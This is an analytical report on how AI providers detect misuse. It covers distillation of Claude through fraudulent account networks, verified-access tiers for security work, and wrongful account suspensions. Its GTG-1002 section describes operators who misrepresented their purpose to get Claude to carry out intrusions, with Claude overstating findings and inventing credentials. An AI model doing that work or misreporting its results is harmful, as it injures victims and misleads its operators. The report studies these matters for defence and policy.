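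Banning accounts also had a limited effect. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This makes payments and timing harder to use as evidence, because two accounts with the same card may have only a reseller in common, and that reseller's customers may include competing laboratories and people who aren't copying models. Investigators can use shared metadata to identify a network, but they need other evidence to determine whose requests each account carried.

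Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning the accounts one by one. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction, and can require suspected users to prove their identity. The identity check is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm, because an honest customer whose usage looks unusual can still pass it.

The two counts for Alibaba imply very different daily rates. The June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or 640,000 a day. The September report attributes over 151 million to Alibaba between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. In the second case, its detectors or its attributions would have missed much of Alibaba's traffic at first.

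### Replies from the companies and from China

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run *Global Times*, according to its article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that, after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours.

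The Chinese government did reply, after US agencies issued their own advisory on 8 September. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of copying models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accusing Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, had made a similar argument about the Alibaba letter in June, before Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

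The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But that doesn't address the charge that companies used false identities and stolen credentials to distil a model without permission. A good rebuttal would have to explain the traffic or show that Anthropic blamed the wrong people for it.

There is little independent support for Anthropic's figures. The US advisory makes similar accusations, but any count of the AI companies' traffic would probably come from the companies themselves. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has raised the same problem since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of such attacks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, the three now share information through the Frontier Model Forum to help detect the attacks, which could reveal a network that spreads its requests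 over several providers. Because the three companies compete with the accused, their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside audit of the logs would be.

### Figures that Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic wrote in February that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were "distinct from normal usage patterns", but it did not publish the normal patterns. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often legitimate customers send thousands of near-identical prompts, or how many groups of unrelated accounts share a payment method. Anthropic also did not publish a false-positive rate or the number of networks its investigators examined and cleared, so outsiders can't work out the precision of its detectors. The size of the campaigns doesn't show precision either, because a detector could find 24,000 fraudulent accounts and still flag ten times as many honest ones.

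It is also unclear how much Anthropic missed and how quickly it acted. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but had counted 13 million exchanges by the end. In PRADA's public results, by contrast, the Papernot attack on digits lasted 120 queries. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give CNBC details about the Alibaba letter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

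Anthropic has the same good reason to hide its thresholds as to hide Clio's settings. That reason is weaker for error rates, which would help a copier much less. But those rates would need careful definition, because proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A provider that shuts off a stolen key correctly stops the misuse but also cuts off a customer who did nothing wrong.

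## Security work and cyberattacks: the 2025 espionage campaign and verified access

Request volume helps a provider somewhat in telling a maths teacher who wants worked solutions from a laboratory that is copying its model, because the teacher seldom asks for thousands of them. Volume helps less in computer security, where legitimate work often involves many requests. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, scan networks, look for flaws and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), often in bulk. Criminals and spies do the same things with many of the same tools. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed, which a prompt doesn't show. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" as an example of this ambiguity.

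### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and spent the next ten days investigating it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002 by the company. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators misrepresented their purpose to Claude.

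Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main stages. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that this took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had to check them because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work.

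At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. The summary first put the rate at thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the day after publication. The difference matters when choosing a threshold, because thousands of requests a second from one customer would stand out on almost any service, but a legitimate company running many coding agents at once could plausibly reach a few a second.

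Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", but doesn't say whether "sustained" means hours or days, or which of its detectors raised the alarm. It cites the speed and volume of requests as evidence that Claude was working largely alone, not as the reason it began to investigate. The case supports judging an account's activity over time instead of one request at a time. It doesn't show that a comparison with normal use caught the group, because a content classifier that kept finding suspicious requests would also respond to a sustained attack.

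A large share of work done by the model would be a poor warning sign in any case. Wilmers and colleagues reported six agent hours for every employee hour at Anthropic, so agents accounted for 86% of the combined time. That figure measures time and the one for GTG-1002 measures tactical work, so they aren't strictly comparable, but in both cases a person delegates most of a job to agents and checks the results.

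Anthropic also noticed that Claude had read far more data than it had written, and took this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information. A programmer who asks an agent to search a large codebase for one bug would produce the same imbalance.

### Missing evidence in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's report can be criticised because outsiders can check so little of it. Security companies routinely publish technical indicators of an attack, such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their logs for them. Anthropic published no such indicators, and it also left out the number and age of the accounts involved, the total number of requests and the evidence that connected the group to China.

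Some of these omissions have innocent explanations. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list, and Anthropic informed the authorities and affected organisations privately. But Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, and readers have to take it on trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that security teams should adopt AI for defence.

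The missing details make it impossible to say how well any particular baseline would have worked. A sudden turn to network intrusion would have been a strong signal if the accounts had been used for ordinary programming for years, but if the group opened them for the campaign, there was no earlier normal use to compare it with.

### All users, security professionals or the account's own past

Whether an account's behaviour looks unusual depends on which accounts it is compared with. For example, a hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to penetration testers. In one week, 505 accounts each run more than 5,000 network scans. Five belong to attackers and 500 to testers doing their jobs.

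| Comparison group | How unusual the scanning looks | What an alarm would catch |
|---|---|---|
| All users | About 1 account in 20,000 does this much | All five attackers and 500 testers, for a precision of 1% |
| Penetration testers | 1 in 20 does this much | With a threshold at the busiest 1% of testers, about 100 testers and perhaps one attacker, if the attackers scan about as much as the other heavy users |
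| The account's own past | Depends on the account | Testers who start a big contract after a quiet month, but not attackers who have scanned heavily since their first day |

The results differ because each comparison flags a different kind of person. Comparing scanning activity across all users mostly flags people who work in security, few of whom are attackers. Comparing it among testers flags the busiest testers, and comparing it with each user's own past activity flags people whose work has changed. Belonging to any of these groups is not the same as attacking someone without permission. To find attackers, a provider has to choose a feature on which they differ from the comparison group.

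Security professionals would probably have been the best comparison group for GTG-1002, with a focus on what the account did after it got in. The volume of scanning would not have distinguished the account from a professional tester's, and neither would the number of targets, since a large testing firm can easily have 30 clients. But Claude extracted large amounts of private data from some victims and sorted it by its intelligence value, while a tester normally needs to prove only that she could have reached the data. Anthropic's July 2026 help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, reflects this difference by listing mass data extraction among activities with little or no legitimate defensive use, and vulnerability exploitation among those with a legitimate defensive use.

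That comparison would have detected the attackers only after they were inside a victim's network. It also requires the provider to know which accounts belong to security professionals. If the provider relies on what users say about themselves, anyone willing to lie can choose their comparison group. Inferring the group from behaviour is no better, because an attacker behaves like a security tester for most of an attack.

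### Checking who the user is

Since early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this problem by asking people who do security work to verify their identity. Verification lets the provider know what to expect from an account without relying on logs. For example, the provider might know from the first day that an account belongs to a testing firm whose staff break into clients' web servers with permission. It can then compare the firm's conduct with what the firm said it would do, so fraudulent invoices would stand out even though heavy scanning is expected.

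Verifying some users also makes flags on the remaining accounts more likely to be correct. Suppose 450 of the 500 busy testers in the invented service verify their identities, and the provider stops treating their scans as suspicious. The detector's flags now cover only 50 testers and five attackers, so precision rises from 1% to 9% with the same detector. The 50 testers who didn't verify, or couldn't, are worse off, because a reviewer who opens one of their cases has more reason to suspect them. And if one of the five attackers has stolen a verified tester's account, the detector no longer flags that attacker.

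### OpenAI's programme, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its scale of dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Content classifiers looked for suspicious security activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, an older, less capable model. Affected users could get the newer model back by verifying their identity, according to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*. Companies could request access for a whole team.

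The programme then grew quickly and added tiers:

| 2026 | Main models | What verified users gained |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Use of the model for risky security work without a switch to GPT-5.2 |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | For the highest tiers, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Fewer refusals from Sol in a lower tier, Daybreak Blue; the Cyber model in a higher one, Daybreak Red |
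| September | GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals for Daybreak Red; normal safeguards for most Daybreak Blue users |

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which announced the April expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the signals of trust around them as well as on the model. This comes close to judging the same request differently for different people. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reported that the company's support for defenders also grew, from $10 million in credits in February to $1 billion in September.

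Passing the basic check did not always give users much more access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's own figures for how often its models complied with a set of requests from defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. The requests were presumably high-risk, since OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for everyday defensive work. TechRadar could not verify the figures. If they are right, OpenAI reserved almost all of this riskier work for Daybreak Red.

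The same thing happened with the newest general models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that in August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra could write working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity, and paused some work on the model. At the end of November, Daybreak Blue users still had normal safeguards on Astra unless their organisation had Daybreak Red approval, according to OpenAI's guide to the programme. The newer GPT-6.2 models require Daybreak Red for everyone.

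OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Daybreak Red is for organisations, which must also enforce single sign-on, a central login for their staff. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, needs further approval, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests to it only from network addresses on an approved list.

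Much of this protects accounts from thieves, which makes sense because a verified account is worth stealing. It also helps with building a per-user baseline, since an individual's account has one known owner.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access. On 6 October 2026, the company divided it into three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

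| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
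| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Evidence of a real testing team or firm, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The requirements for testing firms show what Anthropic accepts as a sign of honest work. A firm can qualify with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without either must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference with the private details removed.

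These are reasonable signs, but a government that runs an espionage campaign could probably create most of them by setting up a company and waiting. Anthropic appears to have considered this, as an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that the law where an organisation operates could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

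The tiers could provide the comparison group that was missing in 2025. If every account in the Red Team tier belongs to a tester whose firm has passed these checks, Anthropic can measure how testers ordinarily use Claude and look for accounts that differ. It hasn't said whether it does this. Such a baseline would describe only established firms, and might make a self-taught tester's habits look more unusual than they are.

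### Monitoring after approval

Both companies keep monitoring people they have approved. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails) and the mass destruction of data. It requires most members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

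OpenAI's classifiers also keep running on its API models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access, and the customer can appeal to regain it before a seven-day period ends. If a business labels each request with a code for the user who made it, OpenAI may cut off only the user involved, after a human review and warnings. Without these codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. The penalty therefore depends partly on whether the provider can tell users apart, as baselines did in the case of Cloudflare's anonymous user.

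The most useful baseline would be the scope of the particular job, meaning the systems a client has agreed to let a tester attack. If a firm has permission to test a hospital's web servers and its agent starts probing a bank, the probing is misuse even though it looks like any other penetration test. OpenAI's rules count work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's general instructions require applicants to submit the scope of each job. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI tells developers to check an agent's actions against the approved scope themselves. Both providers therefore rely on customers to compare the work with its scope, and to do so honestly.

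### Legitimate developers who lost access

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its classifiers would sometimes flag honest work, and some users didn't know when this had happened. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer posted a log from 12 February showing that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The customer had noticed only that the model was slower and felt different. This is one anonymous post, but it fits OpenAI's description of the switch. The company was still adding notices to its products at the time. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that the company was using false triggers to take the model away until people proved their identity.

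The complaints continued into the summer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a blog about OpenAI's Codex tools, collected complaints made from May to July by security staff, system administrators and game designers. In one case, a software update on 9 July caused Codex to mistake routine saving of code to a private online store for data theft. In late August, the same blog's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) listed words that seemed to set off the classifier, such as "secrets", "token" and "sync". Programmers use these words constantly, and a "secret" is usually a stored password. The reports are second-hand and can't show how common the errors were. OpenAI expected its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, though on such a large service that could still be many people.

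Verification introduces its own errors. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told these users to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that he had held approved access for more than a month, lost it through the fault, and then failed the new check. Support staff told him they could not change the result, and their instructions prevent them from explaining which checks led to a refusal. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user described losing access one day after receiving it.

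Anthropic warned in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users would still run into blocks on legitimate work. Neither company has published how often either happens.

### People who can't or won't verify

The case for verification is that the alternatives are worse for honest experts. Without verification, a provider has to either block risky security work for everyone, which stops defenders from finding flaws before attackers do, or allow it for everyone and try to identify the attackers afterwards. The invented service had a hundred innocent testers for every attacker, and no threshold on scanning could separate them.

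But the checks favour established people and firms. An independent researcher can get the lowest tier at either company, but neither lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, however skilled they are. A new testing firm may have to wait a year to meet Anthropic's business requirement unless it has other proof. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and its age limit excludes teenagers, some of whom are good at finding flaws. These people may be doing the same work as the approved firms, but they are limited to the models and safeguards that the provider considers suitable for users it doesn't know.

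Verification also requires people to hand over sensitive information, and some honest researchers prefer to work under pseudonyms. A stolen passport or face scan is harder to replace than a stolen password. A provider that checks identities and keeps prompts also has a record of who was looking for flaws in which software. That record helps investigators if the person attacks someone, but it would also be valuable to a thief because it could reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

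Both companies also offer security services that require less trust in the user. Under OpenAI's partner programme, sixteen named firms, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, can use its models on behalf of clients who never use the models themselves. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) notes that safeguards such as identity checks, defined scopes and logging vary from one job to the next. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that lets customers use the company's most capable model only to get a list of flaws in their own code, with suggested fixes.

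A tool with one job is easier to monitor than a chatbot because its range of normal use is much narrower, as with the Unix programs in Axelsson's review. But the scanner cannot replace a penetration tester, and Anthropic offered it only to Enterprise customers when it launched with the new model in August.

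## When ordinary users are flagged: account suspensions at Google and Anthropic

Penetration testers expect their work to set off alarms now and then, but most people find out that a detector has flagged them only when a product stops working, and they often can't tell why. In 2026, Google and Anthropic both restored accounts they had suspended, and users' reports of those cases give some idea of the harm a mistake can do.

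### The OpenClaw suspensions of February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that manages email, browses the web and runs programs on its owner's computer. It appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that it has more than 219,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenClaw needs a model to work with, and many people connected it to Gemini through Antigravity, Google's coding app. They used OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account on another service without their password. A flat monthly subscription then covered their requests, which was much cheaper for heavy users than paying for each token through the API.

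In February 2026, Google began blocking these users. According to The Indian Express (2026), Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said on 23 February that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for everyone else. He conceded that some of the blocked users had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access. PiunikaWeb (2026) adds that in many of the blocked accounts, over 90% of the traffic came through outside software rather than Antigravity.

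Most of these flags were probably correct in that the accounts had broken Google's terms. The terms did not allow people to power other products with Antigravity's servers, and a test for accounts with 90% outside traffic measures almost exactly that. But subscribers who connected a popular assistant to a service they paid for were not attacking it, so "malicious" was the wrong word. Some users also complained that the terms had not mentioned OpenClaw by name.

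Other flags may have been false positives. In the forum thread *I got banned in AntiGravity*, a user wrote that he had tried a similar tool, OpenCode, but had never linked it to his Google account. A Google employee replied by quoting the rule. Another user had set OpenClaw to use a different company's model, but he unknowingly broke the rule when a setting left over from an old test made it fall back to Antigravity.

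### How a popular tool can look like an attack

Suppose an agent checks its owner's inbox every five minutes, day and night, and sends the model four requests each time, for a total of 1,152 a day. The invented account used earlier to illustrate Denning's test had a mean of 40 requests a day and a standard deviation of 4, so its score would be 278. If 10,000 subscribers install the agent in the same week, the provider receives about 11.5 million extra requests a day, all in much the same format.

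A criminal who controlled 10,000 stolen accounts could produce traffic very similar to that of subscribers whose accounts behave alike because they run the same software. A per-user baseline would flag both groups, and so would a search for coordinated accounts, although only the stolen accounts have a single operator.

Third-party harnesses also remove some of the evidence a provider would normally use to tell ordinary users from attackers. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. Clubic's *Pourquoi Anthropic vient de couper l'accès à de nombreuses applications utilisant Claude* reports that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said in January that these harnesses produce unusual traffic without telemetry, the technical data an official app sends to its maker. Without telemetry, Anthropic found it harder to help users who were banned or hit a usage limit.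 Some harnesses also imitated Claude Code to avoid Anthropic's blocks, which made them look even more like an attacker's tools.

The extra load does harm even if nobody intends it. According to News Ghana's *Anthropic Ends Free Third-Party Access for Claude Code Subscribers* (2026), running one OpenClaw agent for a full day costs $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for this kind of use. From 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance with OpenClaw and charged them separately, with a one-time credit to soften the change. Developers disliked this too, but it dealt with the cost without closing their accounts.

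Before banning people, a provider can check whether their traffic comes from a popular tool. It can compare the accounts' ages and payment methods, as with any suspected network, and see whether the surge follows the release of a widely discussed program. It can also write to the program's author. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that Google had simply banned people, whereas Anthropic contacted him when there was a problem. One change to OpenClaw's code could have altered the traffic from thousands of accounts.

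### Three weeks of appeals, then a general reinstatement

In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, Khoshbahar described losing access to a $249-a-month subscription without notice. He argued that Google should have blocked the connection to OpenClaw instead of restricting his account. When an employee advised him to report the problem through Antigravity's feedback button, he replied that he could not get into the app.

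Others in the thread had similar trouble. Google Cloud support sent one customer to Google One, the subscription service, whose staff sent him back. Another waited three weeks before Google cited a "zero tolerance policy" and said it could not reverse the suspension. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a user who did conservation work for a non-profit said he had corrected the offending setting the evening before Google blocked him.

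Google and its users disagreed about which services the suspensions covered. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google had cut access only to Antigravity, but the support reply in Khoshbahar's thread shows that the suspensions also covered Gemini CLI (Google's command-line tool) and other services that used the same private API. A few people said they had lost their whole Google accounts. One posted an email announcing this, but it cited only a policy violation, without mentioning OpenClaw, so it doesn't establish the cause.

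PiunikaWeb reports that on 27 February Google said it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, including those who knew the rule against them. A Google employee described a "system-wide automated unban" in the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*. The rule remained in force, and Google added the names of prohibited tools to its FAQ. Later posts in the thread reported new bans.

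Several users guessed at what had triggered their suspensions. One, in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, suspected that running an old version of the app on an old Mac had put a hidden security flag on his login. Another, in *[URGENT] Antigravity CLI 403 PERMISSION_DENIED (Violation of Terms of Service) Error*, blamed his switching between network proxies. Either could be right, and network changes are a common sign of a stolen account. But Google has published nothing confirming that a hidden flag or trust score caused the suspensions.

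### The November suspension and Google's explanation

On 28 November 2026, a software developer named Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Antigravity had required him to verify his identity before he could use its models, and that his account was disabled while he was trying to do so. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers took it as proof that they could lose their email by using Gemini.

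Google restored the account within a day and published an explanation on 30 November, which NDTV Profit reprinted in full. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", caused by automated systems that look for anomalous signs of hijacking or abuse. It compared these systems to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access and said the false positive was unrelated to any use of Gemini or Antigravity.

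Dunnagan said that activating a trial after a long period of inactivity had tripped Google's fraud detection (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). This is plausible, because a thief who takes over a forgotten account also suddenly starts using it and signs up for things. Google confirmed the false positive but did not mention inactivity or a trial in its statement. If Dunnagan was right, he may have been flagged partly for signing up for a product, and not for anything he asked a model to do.

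In the suspension notice, Google gave different grounds: someone appeared to have created or used the account along with several other accounts to break its policies, and a bot might have created it. These grounds suggest bulk registration more than hijacking. Dunnagan had said it was a secondary account, which would be consistent with a link to at least one other, but many people keep a second account for work or to try new software.

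The comparison with a bank is fair for the detector but fits the response less well. A bank that doubts a payment can often hold it and text the customer. Google disabled an account that can hold someone's email, photos and files, and that they may need to reset their passwords elsewhere.

The developer Ed Andersen also complained that weekend, saying that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. He did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, although some people who shared his post assumed he had. Google's statement dealt only with Dunnagan's case.

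### What Google changed, and what it left alone

Google promised to reduce false positives and, from 1 December, to let many more suspended users recover their accounts by entering a code from a text message. It also rewrote Antigravity's terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the two versions. The old terms allowed Google to suspend or terminate "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new terms, a user who commits a violation can lose access to Antigravity and can appeal, but the rest of their Google account is not affected.

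The new terms also let developers run Antigravity from inside other coding tools, but they don't clearly permit using an Antigravity login to reach Gemini without Antigravity, as the OpenClaw users had done. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* still advised developers to use a separate API key for outside tools.

The protection is narrow. ASCII.jp's *Googleアカウント1回の違反で全停止の問題に進展？* (2026) notes that the terms for the consumer version of Gemini, Gmail, Photos and Drive still allow Google to suspend other products after a serious enough violation. The new Antigravity terms wouldn't have helped Dunnagan, because Google suspended him because it suspected him of something else. The text-message check might have helped if it had worked before the suspension took full effect.

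Dunnagan also had help that most people lack, since a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that some Hacker News users described the ordinary appeals process as largely automated and unclear.

Some developers responded by planning to use Gemini only through throwaway accounts. This protects their email but makes it harder for Google to distinguish normal use from misuse. A throwaway account has no history to serve as a baseline, and its owner has other accounts, which was one of the grounds in Dunnagan's notice. People who use throwaway accounts because they fear a false positive may therefore make one more likely.

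### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Google reinstated everyone in February, whether or not they had broken the rules, so the reinstatement cannot show how many of the original flags were wrong. Appeal statistics have a similar problem, even when staff decide each case separately.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals between January and June 2026. Earlier editions covered the second half of 2024 (published in February 2025; Anthropic, 2025) and each half of 2025.

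| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

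Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have found more of them or become more lenient, but the counts don't show which.

None of the percentages is a false-positive rate. Calculating one requires the number of legitimate accounts Anthropic banned by mistake and the total number of legitimate accounts, including those it never touched. Reversals are a poor estimate of mistaken bans, because only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal and the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Some innocent users may give up and open another account, and some guilty users may appeal because they have nothing to lose. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or reverse a ban.

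If the 42,000 reversals were Anthropic's only mistakes, 0.37% of its bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. For a hypothetical service with 100 million legitimate accounts, these totals would give false-positive rates of 0.04% and 1.2%. The true number of wrong bans could be below 42,000 or above 1.2 million, because reviewers may have restored some accounts that had broken the rules or rejected many valid appeals.

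*报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) takes the low success rate of appeals as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban thousands of innocent people than miss one offender, but the rate would also be low if most of the people who appealed had broken the rules. The article's individual stories are more informative, though nobody has verified them. One paying customer lost access on 3 October without warning, and the refusal of his appeal did not cite a specific rule. Another user reported being banned 15 minutes after signing up, before sending any messages. If so, Anthropic had no conversation to judge and must have relied on something else, such as the user's location.

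The bans also don't measure how well anomaly detection works. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company uses content classifiers and matches uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material. Neither method needs a baseline. Anthropic also bans people who sign up from countries it doesn't serve. It doesn't publish how many bans came from each method, so an outsider can't tell how often unusual behaviour alone led to one.

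### Matching the response to the flag

Providers have several options short of a ban. Anthropic's help page on appeals says it may warn users whose prompts seem to break the rules. For API customers, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity while leaving its members' own accounts open. Any member can ask for a review of the hold. Banned users can generally export their data, though some violations lead to restrictions.

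Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has also been able to ask some flagged users to prove their identity instead of banning them, according to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*. The check can involve a government ID and a face scan, so it burdens an innocent user more than entering a code sent to their phone. Providers can also impose rate limits. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic throttled Claude Code in 2025 after saying that some users were running it around the clock.

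The cheaper a response is for an innocent user, the less certain the provider needs to be before using it. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is misusing the service, B the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost to the user if it isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that stopping one misuser is worth 100 hours of an innocent person's time. The costs below are also invented:

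| Response | What an innocent user loses | Assumed cost | Probability of misuse needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | A moment's attention | 2 minutes | 1 in 3,000 |
| Human review | Some privacy, if staff read the conversations | 5 minutes of staff time | 1 in 1,200 |
| Warning | Time spent working out what went wrong | 10 minutes | 1 in 600 |
| Rate limit for a day | Some of the day's work | 2 hours | 2% |
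| Loss of one service for a week | Work that depends on it | 20 hours | 17% |
| Permanent loss of a whole account | Email, photos, files and access to other services | 900 hours | 90% |

In the earlier example of a large chatbot service, 0.9% of the flagged users were misusers, which is enough to justify any of the first three responses. For each misuser, about 111 innocent people would spend less than four hours altogether entering a code. If the same people were suspended for a week, they would lose more than 2,200 hours to prevent 100 hours' worth of harm.

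The same detector can therefore have several thresholds. A fairly unusual score might lead to a request for a code, and only a much higher score or a failed check to a suspension. The table makes these responses look easier to justify than they are, because it assumes that each one stops all the misuse. If a warning stopped only one misuser in ten, the provider would need a probability of misuse of about 1 in 60 to justify it. The harm from misuse also varies. Help with a weapon could be so dangerous that a provider should cut off the AI service on much weaker evidence, but taking away the user's photos as well would prevent little further harm.

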